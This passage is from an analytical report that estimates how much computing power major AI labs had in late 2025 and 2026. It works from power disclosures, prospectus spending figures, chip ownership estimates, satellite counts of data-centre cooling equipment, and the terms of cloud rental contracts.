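That makes 1.21 million, close to the 1.19 million from Epoch AI's full model. The estimate depends far more on total power than on the split between chips. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. Raising total power from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts increases it from about 870,000 to 1.64 million, a range that covers nearly all of Epoch AI's 90% interval.

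### Testing the 1.4 gigawatts against Anthropic's spending

Press reports put Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill at $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's. Yet OpenAI's memo puts Anthropic's power capacity at about 75% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI lists several possible explanations: Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, paid less for its chips, used chips that do less work per watt, or counted its costs differently.

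Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, which appeared after Epoch AI published its estimate, helps to test the first of these. The company's compute and infrastructure expense was $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the amended prospectus, gives $4.38 billion for the first nine months and revenue of $4.585 billion for the full year. Global Data Center Hub reports that the full-year expense was 160% of revenue, which makes it about $7.3 billion. Subtracting one total from the next gives the quarters:

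| Period | Compute and infrastructure expense | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $2.05 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about $2.95 billion | $11.8 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $3.3 billion | $13.4 billion |

Anthropic's spending rose steeply towards the end of the year. At the turn of the year, its annual rate was about $12.6 billion, midway between the last two rates. That is 52% of the $24.4 billion calculated for OpenAI, whereas Anthropic's reported annual bill was 42% of OpenAI's. OpenAI's spending may also have risen late in the year, which would make the true percentage lower.

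The late increase explains only part of the discrepancy. Anthropic's estimated compute is 68% of OpenAI's in H100e, a lower ratio than for power because Trainium2 is less power-efficient than Blackwell. To get 68% of the compute for 52% of the money, Anthropic must have paid about a quarter less per H100e-hour. This is plausible, since Trainium2s and TPUs are generally cheaper to rent than Nvidia chips of the same speed, but the reported totals don't confirm it.

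The filing also allows an estimate of Anthropic's compute from spending, without relying on OpenAI's memo. At the survey prices of $1.30 to $1.60 an hour, $12.6 billion a year would rent between 0.9 and 1.1 million H100e. Reaching 1.19 million would require a price of about $1.21. The $12.6 billion may also cover some infrastructure besides chips, which would lower the estimate further. The filing therefore provides no evidence that the memo understated Anthropic's compute. If anything, it suggests that the memo's figure of 1.4 gigawatts was slightly too high, or that Anthropic had negotiated good prices.

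### What Project Rainier adds

Outsiders can estimate part of Anthropic's compute from the data centres it uses. Amazon built a group of them for Anthropic, called Project Rainier, which run on Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that the main campus, in Indiana, held about 700,000 Trainium2s at the end of 2025. These were equivalent to 470,000 H100e and drew just over 600 megawatts. Amazon has another large site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e, and at least one industry analyst says that it also serves Anthropic, though possibly not exclusively.

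Together the two sites suggest that Anthropic had Trainium2s equivalent to 500,000 to 700,000 H100s, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate of the company's total compute. The rest consists of Nvidia chips, TPUs and perhaps more Trainiums in buildings that Anthropic shares with other customers, where satellite photographs can't show which chips Anthropic uses.

Rainier is therefore good evidence for a minimum but weaker evidence for the total. Epoch AI also used the campus's size to choose Trainium2's share of Anthropic's power, so the agreement between Rainier and the final estimate is partly a result of that choice.

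Amazon's figures provide a check on the 1.4-gigawatt estimate for Anthropic. Amazon said it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2s by early 2026, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts went to Trainium2s, Anthropic was using 58% of them, which is believable for by far the largest outside customer. If Anthropic's total were much higher, it would have to be using nearly all of Amazon's Trainium2s or renting far more computing power from Google and from Nvidia's customers than Epoch AI assumes.

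The same test would not work for OpenAI, whose compute was spread over more sites. Its one working Stargate campus, at Abilene, was smaller than the Indiana campus.

### How far ahead OpenAI was

Nobody has published a power figure for Anthropic for the end of 2024, so Epoch AI estimated its compute from spending alone. It estimated that Anthropic was then spending $3.58 billion a year, slightly less than the $4 billion implied by smooth growth, because it expected growth to have been faster later in 2025. The filing supports that expectation. Dividing $3.58 billion by the 8,760 hours in a year and a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour gives 209,000 H100e.

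Comparing that figure with OpenAI's 384,000 mixes two methods and gives OpenAI a lead of 1.8 to 1. Using spending for both labs gives a lead of 2.4 to 1. Anthropic's apparent growth in 2025, almost sixfold, also mixes methods, because its 2024 figure comes from spending and its 2025 figure from power. If the spending method overstated Anthropic's compute in 2024, as it seems to have overstated OpenAI's, Anthropic's compute actually grew even faster.

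By the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. The 90% intervals for the two labs overlap, but Epoch AI is nearly certain that OpenAI had significantly more, partly because it had raised about 50% more money that year. The comparison slightly favours Anthropic because its total includes chips that cloud companies use to sell access to its models, while OpenAI's total probably excludes such chips.

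These estimates are for a date almost a year ago, and Epoch AI has not made a formal one for the end of 2026. It does cite testimony from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company's compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, about three times its 2025 bill. Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026. Even if Anthropic spends no more in the fourth quarter than in the third, it will spend nearly $29 billion over the year, or 57% of OpenAI's budget.

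OpenAI told its investors in April that its lead was widening, but Anthropic's bills suggest that the gap in spending has narrowed. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that each lab would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by December, well above the 3 to 4 that OpenAI had predicted for Anthropic. The bills don't show how much the gap in chips has narrowed, because prices have risen too. Epoch AI noted a rise of about 30% in rental prices between the start of the year and May, and Anthropic blamed a fall in its third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices, according to Sacra. Dividing Anthropic's latest bill by a 2025 price would therefore overestimate how many chips it has.

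## Estimating the share that Google, Meta and SpaceX give their AI labs

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI mostly use chips that their parent companies own, so analysts have no large cloud bill to divide by a rental price. For Google and Meta, analysts instead count the chips the parent owns, subtract those not yet running, and estimate how much of the rest goes to the lab. They can get reasonable figures for the first step from company accounts and market research, but the last step is mostly guesswork. The share is easier to estimate for SpaceX, because nearly all its AI chips were in two places and, until May 2026, only one lab used them.

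### Who owns the world's AI chips

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by first working out how many each maker has sold, mostly by dividing reported revenue by average prices. It then splits the total, equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, among buyers. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums are easy to assign because through 2025 the two companies kept their chips and only rented them out. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company does not publish how much each end customer buys.

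Nvidia often discloses what share of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, usually about half. Epoch AI divides that half among the companies by averaging outside analysts' estimates and adjusting them to fit Nvidia's totals. This puts Google's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 8% in 2024 and 9% in 2025. Nvidia had sold about 13 million H100e of chips by the end of 2025, and 9% of that is 1.17 million. Hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less than other customers, so they get 3% to 6% more chips for each dollar than the average buyer. That raises the estimate of Google's Nvidia chips to just over 1.2 million H100e, close to the 1.23 million in Epoch AI's full model.

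Epoch AI used Meta's capital spending to check its estimate of the company's share of Nvidia's sales. If that share had stayed at its 2024 level of 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. That is unlikely because Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centres, so Epoch AI raised its estimate for 2025 to about 13%.

By this count, Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and TPUs made up almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100e. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. The count also omits Meta's own MTIA chips, which the company used in fairly small numbers in 2025.

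### From chips owned to chips running

These totals count chips from the day of sale, so they include some that are not yet running. CoreWeave said its installations took about three months in early 2025 and a few weeks by the end of that year. Problems with new hardware can add to the delay. Many of Nvidia's GB200 racks overheated in early 2025, and Epoch AI cites reports that this delayed their use for months after delivery.

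The deployment lag matters so much because purchases are growing so fast. If chips take one quarter to start running, the chips running today are those a company owned a quarter ago:

Share running = chips owned one lag ago ÷ chips owned now

Google's total grew 3.7-fold in 2025, from 1.36 million to 4.98 million H100e. That is 38% a quarter at a steady rate, so if new chips took one quarter to start running, 72% of the total would be running. Epoch AI uses the actual pattern of purchases and gets 69%. A lag of half a quarter would raise the share to about 87%, and a lag of two quarters would lower it to 55%. Meta's total grew more slowly, about 2.8-fold, so a one-quarter lag would mean 74% of its chips were running.

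Using one lag for every chip underestimates the number of running chips when purchases are growing. Suppose a company owned one million chips a year ago and owns three million now. Two-thirds of its chips wait a year in storage, and the rest start at once. A typical chip waits a year, so the formula counts only the one million chips owned a year ago. The true number is 1.67 million, because a third of the two million chips bought since then are already running. Real delays vary much less than this, but the error would still make the estimates for Google and Meta too low.

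The table shows the full calculation for both companies, with 90% ranges in brackets. Each figure is the median of a simulation, so multiplying the rows does not give exactly the results shown.

| Step | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned (H100e) | 4.98 million (4.25–5.85 million) | 2.31 million (1.87–2.84 million) |
| Share running | 69% (55–88%) | 74% (62–91%) |
| Chips running (H100e) | 3.42 million (2.62–4.55 million) | 1.72 million (1.31–2.29 million) |
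| Lab's share of running chips | 46% (32–67%) | 52% (33–81%) |
| Rented from other companies (H100e) | – | 91,000 (0–279,000) |
| Lab's total (H100e) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 996,000 (606,000–1.64 million) |

### Where DeepMind's 46% comes from

Google rents out part of its compute through Google Cloud and uses the rest itself, and DeepMind's models run on both sides. Businesses reach Gemini through Google Cloud. The Gemini chatbot, the AI summaries in Google Search and DeepMind's research all run on the internal side. Epoch AI therefore adds two parts together:

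DeepMind's share = (Cloud's share × DeepMind's part of Cloud) + (internal share × DeepMind's part of internal use)

With its central values, that is 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46.

Only the 0.50 comes from Google. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said at a Morgan Stanley conference that the company expected to give around half of its computing capacity to Cloud in 2025, and in February 2026 Google forecast "just over half" for 2026. Google did not specify whether it measured capacity in electricity, money or calculating speed. If Cloud has newer chips than the rest of the company, for instance, half of the electricity would power more than half of the H100e.

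Epoch AI estimates that 35% of Cloud's capacity serves Gemini to businesses, with a range of 20% to 60%. Cloud's half came to about 1.7 million running H100e, which also had to supply outside customers such as Anthropic. Epoch AI thinks Gemini's business customers used less than 1 million H100e, because Anthropic probably had less than that for serving all its users and appears to sell more AI to businesses than Google does. This comparison sets a rough ceiling but gives little reason to choose 35% over 25% or 45%.

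Alphabet's accounts contain some indirect evidence for the 57% figure. In 2025, Google's parent company spent $16.76 billion on "Alphabet-level activities", which are mainly shared AI research but also include legal costs and philanthropy. OpenAI spent $19 billion on R&D that year, of which about $8 billion, or 42%, went on compute. The same share of Alphabet's $16.76 billion would be about $7 billion. DeepMind's chips are cheap because TPUs cost less to run than Nvidia chips of similar speed and no cloud company adds a profit. Epoch AI puts their cost at under $1 per H100e-hour. At $1, $7 billion would pay for about 800,000 H100e running all year, and at 80 cents it would pay for about 1 million.

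The half of its computing power that Google uses internally is about 1.7 million H100e. A 57% share of that is about 975,000 H100e, which has to cover the Gemini chatbot and the summaries in Google Search as well as research. The accounts therefore suggest that 57% is reasonable and perhaps a little low.

SemiAnalysis gives a much higher figure, estimating that DeepMind's training alone, presumably including research, took about 40% of all Google's compute. Adding Epoch AI's estimate for Cloud would bring DeepMind's share to at least 57% and its total to nearly 2 million H100e, more than the 1.74 million estimated for OpenAI. But if Cloud has half of Google's compute, this would leave only 10% for everything else, including Google's consumer AI products and its advertising systems. Google earns about as much from advertising as Meta does, and Meta uses a large part of its chips to choose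 which ads and posts to show. SemiAnalysis's 40% is therefore hard to reconcile with Google's "around half" for Cloud, unless the two companies were measuring different things.

Epoch AI says that both of DeepMind's shares involve "significant guesswork", and they affect the estimate more than any other input. Moving both from the bottom to the top of their ranges raises DeepMind's total from about 1 million to 2.4 million H100e. Changing the share of chips running from 55% to 88% raises it only from 1.3 million to 2 million. Epoch AI had no statement from Google about Cloud for 2024, so it applied the 2025 share with a wider range and estimated 420,000 H100e, with a range from 214,000 to 775,000.

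It is also unclear which of Google's chips should count as DeepMind's. DeepMind's researchers may do work that improves Google's advertising, and nobody outside the company knows how Google would classify the chips they use for that work. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more compute at the end of 2025, even though Google as a company had about twice as many working chips as OpenAI used.

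### Meta's recommendation systems

Meta had no cloud business in 2025, so the main unknown is how many of its chips it used to select posts and advertisements. These recommendation systems are now large AI models built on the same transformer design as chatbots, and Meta credits them with much of its growth. Its advertising business brings in more than $200 billion a year, so even a small improvement in these systems could pay for many chips.

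In early 2025 Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business and not to generative AI. Generative AI could still have received most of Meta's AI spending. Suppose that 70% of capital spending went to AI of all kinds and 51% to the core business. Generative AI would then get 49%, and recommendation systems and other AI in the core business would get 21%, so generative AI would account for 70% of AI spending. If Meta spent much more than 51% on its core business, that share could be far lower.

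Other evidence suggests that Meta's AI lab gets about half of the company's compute. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimated that roughly half of the compute Meta added in 2025 went to the lab. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but a small team could have that without most of the company's chips. The best evidence for a minimum share is from late 2024, when Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its frontier models. That cluster made up about 15% of Meta's AI compute at the time.

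Epoch AI chose a median of just over 50% for the lab's share, with a range from 33% to 80%, and called the choice "vibe-sy". Its estimate of 996,000 H100e for Meta's lab is half of Meta's 1.72 million running H100e, plus a small allowance for chips Meta had begun to rent. Even 80% would be less than 1.4 million, so it is fairly safe to conclude that Meta's lab had less compute than OpenAI. It is much less clear whether Meta's lab had less than Anthropic, which had an estimated 1.19 million.

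### Counting the chips at Colossus

Epoch AI counts the chips at SpaceX's two sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, from public statements, company filings and satellite photographs.

The photographs are useful because of the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so a site's cooling has to roughly match the power of its computers. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit on the roof or beside the building, counts the units and their fans, and measures their size. It has compared these features with the stated capacity of hundreds of cooling products, which lets it estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Then:

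IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. The step from IT power to chips is the same as for OpenAI.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit listed a cooling-water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power were between 77% and 118% of figures from other sources, such as chip counts, where it could check them. However, it had adjusted its model using some of the same data, so its estimates for new sites may be less accurate. A separate analysis suggests that an estimate will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

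Photographs of Colossus 2 can be compared directly with filings. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a dated history of the site, lists 121 chillers there on 8 September 2025, enough for about 200 megawatts of cooling. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 200 megawatts and thought it would serve roughly 110,000 GB200s, according to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*. SpaceX's filing for its share listing in 2026 described a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s with 210 megawatts of "compute power".

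"Compute power", like OpenAI's gigawatts, can be read in more than one way. A GB200 draws 1,833 watts including its part of the server, so 110,000 of them draw about 202 megawatts. This is close to SpaceX's figure, so Epoch AI concludes that the phrase means the power of the servers alone. Adding 14% for the other equipment in the hall gives 239 megawatts of IT power. An analyst who had only the photograph and read its 200 megawatts as IT power would have estimated about 96,000 chips, 13% too few.

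Colossus 1 is older and better documented. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* traces its growth from a disused Electrolux factory in April 2024 to 100,000 working H100s that September. By July 2025 it had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. This count is based largely on statements by Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, but it is consistent with the site's power supply. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counts about 500 megawatts of grid and turbine power there. The computers need an estimated 340 megawatts, or 476 with cooling and losses at Epoch AI's usual ratio of 1.4.

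The estimate for the end of 2025 is then mostly addition:

- Colossus 1: 200,000 + 30,000 × 2.53 = 276,000 H100e.
- Colossus 2, first cluster: 110,000 × 2.53 = 278,000 H100e.
- Smaller sites and rented chips: about 61,000 H100e, with a range from 30,000 to 122,000.

These add up to 615,000, the figure Epoch AI gave when it announced its estimates in September 2026, with a range of 551,000 to 700,000. Its method page gives 635,000, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000. Most of the difference is probably because the model on that page includes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second cluster was already running by 31 December.

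On the method page, the top of SpaceXAI's range is 1.3 times the bottom, compared with 2.5 times for DeepMind and 2.7 times for Meta's lab. SpaceXAI's range is narrower partly because almost 90% of the estimate comes from two sites whose chip counts the company or Musk had stated, and SpaceX, as a listed company, can now get into legal trouble for misstating the counts. Epoch AI also counted chips already running, so it didn't need to estimate a deployment lag, and it assumed that one lab used them all. Better photographs explain only a small part of the difference.

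### What photographs can and cannot show

Photographs are particularly useful for detecting exaggerated claims. In January 2026, Musk said that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. The Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch AI's images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling, less than a third of what the site's advertised 550,000 Blackwell chips would need. Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May. Its estimate for mid-June was 946 megawatts of IT power and 1.11 million H100e.

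SpaceX's official totals are also higher than the estimates. The company reported 1.0 gigawatt of "nameplate" capacity at the end of March 2026, while Epoch AI's figures for the two sites a week later added up to 830 megawatts of IT power. The difference would make sense if SpaceX counted cooling, which usually adds at least 20%. The company's figure had risen to 1.7 gigawatts by the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026).

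Cooling equipment is only an indirect sign of computing, though. In September 2025 SpaceX removed some of Colossus 1's chillers while it was still building the cooling towers to replace them. Epoch AI lowered its estimate for the site from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e, then raised it again in November. The photographs could not show whether SpaceX had switched off a quarter of its computing power for those weeks. They also cannot show how busy the chips are at any site.

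Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, its model gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to read the images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately.

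Counting from above would not work nearly as well for Google. As of December 2026, Epoch AI's database of data centres covered about 46% of the world's working AI compute, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. The database is missing many smaller sites, and Google spreads its chips widely. Its largest site in the data, at Pryor, has only 637,000 H100e. Even a complete list of sites would not show what Google uses the chips for. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100e and lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)".

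SpaceXAI's compute is becoming harder to estimate for the same reason. By mid-2026 the two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100e, but SpaceX now earns revenue from leasing out computing power, including through reported deals with Anthropic and Google (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). SpaceXAI now shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, a coding-tools company that SpaceX bought in 2026.

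## What cloud contracts add, and what they do not show

Labs that rent their chips sign contracts for computing power years before they receive all of it. These contracts are good evidence of how fast a lab expects to grow, but much weaker evidence of how much computing power it has today, because the announced totals run into the 2030s and include unbuilt data centres.

### How a large contract works

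SpaceX had to describe its contract with Google when it listed its shares, so the terms are unusually clear. According to Verdict, a business news site, Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with ordinary processors and memory. It paid a reduced fee while SpaceX was still adding chips. Particle News' *SpaceX Signs $920 Million-a-Month Compute Deal With Google* reports that if SpaceX missed a 30 September deadline, Google could cancel after a one-month grace period or accept fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee. After December 2026, either company can leave on 90 days' notice.

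At the full fee, 33 months would cost Google about $30 billion. But if either side gives notice at the first opportunity, Google will pay for only about six months, or $5.5 billion.

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much harder to leave. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the prospectus that they set minimum payments Anthropic owes "regardless of actual usage". If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them, though it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

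Anthropic bears the risk of weak demand, and its own customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The cloud providers bear much of the financial risk of delay, because they earn the contract money only as they deliver capacity. But a late data centre still leaves Anthropic short of chips, even if it doesn't have to pay for them.

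### What OpenAI and Anthropic have signed

OpenAI made most of its large commitments in 2025. The table gives the terms that OpenAI and its suppliers announced at the time.

| OpenAI's supplier | Date | Announced value | Length | Stated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion | – | – |
| Oracle | July–September 2025 | over $300 billion | about 5 years | up to 4.5 GW |
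| CoreWeave | March–September 2025 | up to $22.4 billion | – | – |
| Amazon | November 2025 | $38 billion | 7 years | – |
| Amazon | February 2026 | $100 billion more | 8 years | about 2 GW |

These add up to about $710 billion. OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their partnership in April 2026, so the Microsoft figure may have changed since.

Anthropic's figures are more recent. Most come from its amended prospectus of 2 November, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The 5-gigawatt figure for Amazon comes from inter.capital, an investors' site.

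| Anthropic's supplier | Signed | Value | Period | Stated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | March 2026 | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026–July 2033 | – |
| Amazon | April 2026 | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026–April 2036 | up to 5 GW |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026–June 2033 | up to 1 GW |
| SpaceX | May–October 2026 | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | about 325,000 GPUs (June terms) |

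Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for further TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, but does not include this amount in its table of obligations. inter.capital lists about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from Google and the chip designer Broadcom between 2027 and 2031. The two figures may cover some of the same chips, so adding them to the table as separate orders could count those chips twice.

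The first three values in the Anthropic table are minimums, and the SpaceX figure is a maximum. Spread evenly over their terms, the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year. SpaceX's fee will be about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, after full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The SpaceX contract will then cost more per year than the three minimums combined, although it is the one Anthropic can leave most easily.

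Little of the $120.5 billion is certain. In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic could exit one SpaceX agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Even if Anthropic paid the full fee for both from October 2026 until the end of May 2027, it would pay about $25 billion.

### Why the totals are not working capacity

Anthropic's commitments, most of them for computing, totaled $900.9 billion in its amendment of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion, about 8%, is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about half is due by the end of 2030.

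Some of the capacity may never arrive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the commitments, almost a quarter, depends on unmet conditions or comes with a right to terminate. The conditions include suppliers securing financing, buildings and regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the neocloud Lambda ends if Lambda fails to obtain a lease on its facility. Another neocloud, Nscale, has promised only its best efforts to raise financing. According to the prospectus, contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

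Established suppliers also have delays. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned.

Even when a contract goes to plan, the chips can take a long time to come online. In 2025 Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. Epoch AI used CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 to check progress. CoreWeave's revenue that quarter was about $2 billion, and only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10% of it. Months after the deal was announced, Meta was therefore paying at most $200 million a quarter, about a third of the full rate.

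Announced gigawatts can be just as misleading. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts, and Anthropic's minimum payment averages $11 billion a year. At Epoch AI's figure of 754 H100e per megawatt for Trainium2 chips, 5 gigawatts would be about 3.8 million H100e. Spread over that capacity, the payment comes to $0.33 per H100e-hour, about a quarter of the lowest market rent for long contracts in 2025. Newer Trainium chips do more computing per watt, so using them would lower the implied rent further.

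Amazon is very unlikely to be renting chips that cheaply. The simplest explanation is that the $11 billion is a minimum and the 5 gigawatts a maximum, so the two figures refer to different quantities of chips. Amazon's target for 2026 was about 1 gigawatt of Trainium.

### What $1.25 billion a month bought from SpaceX

Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX is one of the few that outsiders can convert into a number of chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all. The passage of SpaceX's filing quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) refers to capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II" and does not divide the fee between the sites.

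SpaceX's final prospectus in June put the number of GPUs at about 325,000. Colossus 1 has about 230,000, which leaves about 95,000 at Colossus 2. Those are probably GB200s. Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said that the company would add GB200 capacity there during June, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The total is then:

- Colossus 1: 276,000 H100e.
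- Colossus 2: 95,000 × 2.53 = 240,000 H100e.

A month has about 730 hours, so the price is:

$1.25 billion ÷ 730 ÷ 516,000 = $3.32 per H100e-hour

The 2025 survey prices were $1.30 to $1.60. With the 30% rise that Epoch AI noted by May 2026, the market rent comes to $1.69 to $2.08, so Anthropic seems to have paid 60% to 100% more than the market rate for a long contract.

Google's contract with SpaceX suggests that Anthropic was not alone in this. If Google's 110,000 GPUs are all Blackwells, it is paying about $4.53 per H100e-hour. Both customers got a large block of chips within months, under contracts they could soon leave, which is worth paying for when chips are scarce.

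The high price can distort estimates of Anthropic's compute. An analyst who knew only the fee and divided it by market rents would conclude that SpaceX was supplying between 820,000 and 1 million H100e, up to twice the likely number. An analyst who assumed that the fee covered only Colossus 1 would make the opposite mistake and get a price of $6.20.

The fee may cover services besides chips, and the exact mix of chips at Colossus 2 is a guess. The later terms are even harder to convert into computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the ceiling had risen to $84.5 billion by late September. It then rose to $120.5 billion in October. The new fee of $3.1 billion a month would rent about 1.3 million H100e at $3.32 per H100e-hour, about 940,000 at Google's price, or about 2 million at a market rent of $2.08.

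### One chip, several claims

SpaceX's reported capacity includes the chips it rents to Anthropic, so adding it to Anthropic's total would count those chips twice. Epoch AI's estimates for labs leave out any capacity a parent company rents to others.

The correction can be large. At the end of 2025, before the contract, SpaceXAI had about 615,000 H100e and Anthropic had about 1.19 million. Counting Colossus 1 under Anthropic instead of SpaceXAI would have reduced SpaceXAI's total to 339,000 and raised Anthropic's to 1.47 million, with no change in the American total.

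Chips can also be rented through longer chains of companies. Microsoft rents GPUs from neoclouds and sells computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the same chip could appear in a neocloud's contract with Microsoft and again in Microsoft's contract with a lab. Google rents chips from SpaceX and rents other chips to Anthropic, which also rents from SpaceX. Adding up all the announced contracts would count some of this capacity two or three times. The same problem arises when Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

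### Models sold through a cloud partner

Businesses can buy access to Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and to OpenAI's models through Microsoft. It is debatable whether the chips that run these services should count toward a lab's total computing power. They run the lab's models for paying customers, but the lab may not be able to switch them to research.

Anthropic and OpenAI have accounted for these sales differently. Anthropic records all the revenue, pays for the chips, and pays the cloud partner a share. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and did not pay for the chips. Since April 2026, it has received no share.

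To estimate how many chips this involves for Anthropic, Epoch AI started with the $360 million the company reportedly paid its cloud partners as their share in 2025. The partners get about half of the gross margin, which is the revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. If that margin was between 40% and 80%, the partners received 20% to 40% of the revenue, so sales through them were between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI settled on roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of what Anthropic earned from inference. Most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training that year, so these sales used only about 10% of its total.

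For OpenAI, Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft's chips would add about 25%. The choice has a noticeable effect on OpenAI's lead at the end of 2025:

| What the totals include | OpenAI (H100e) | Anthropic (H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own accounting | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 1.5 |
| No chips for sales through clouds | 1.74 million | 1.07 million | 1.6 |
| All chips for sales through clouds | 2.18 million | 1.19 million | 1.8 |

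The first row assumes that OpenAI's disclosed power excludes Microsoft's services, which Epoch AI thinks is likely but not certain. The second row is the better guide to what each lab could use for research. The third row is closer to the total computing power the labs' models used.

### How fast spending grew in 2026

OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. In May, Epoch AI cited a report that Anthropic's spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. The prospectus later put its spending at $5.6 billion for the second quarter and $9.86 billion for the third, a 77% rise. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the longer trend at fourfold growth a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

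Anthropic's third-quarter bill included $5.0 billion for short-term compute, about half the total. SpaceX's largest customer paid it almost exactly that amount in the same quarter, and Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic. Neither company's filings confirm that the two figures cover the same chips, but it seems likely that most of the chips are the same.

This split allows a rough estimate of how many chips Anthropic was renting on average between July and September, which had 2,208 hours:

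- Short-term compute at SpaceX's June price: $5.0 billion ÷ 2,208 ÷ $3.32 = 0.68 million H100e.
- Everything else at $1.21 to $1.60, the range of prices considered for the end of 2025: 1.4 to 1.8 million H100e.

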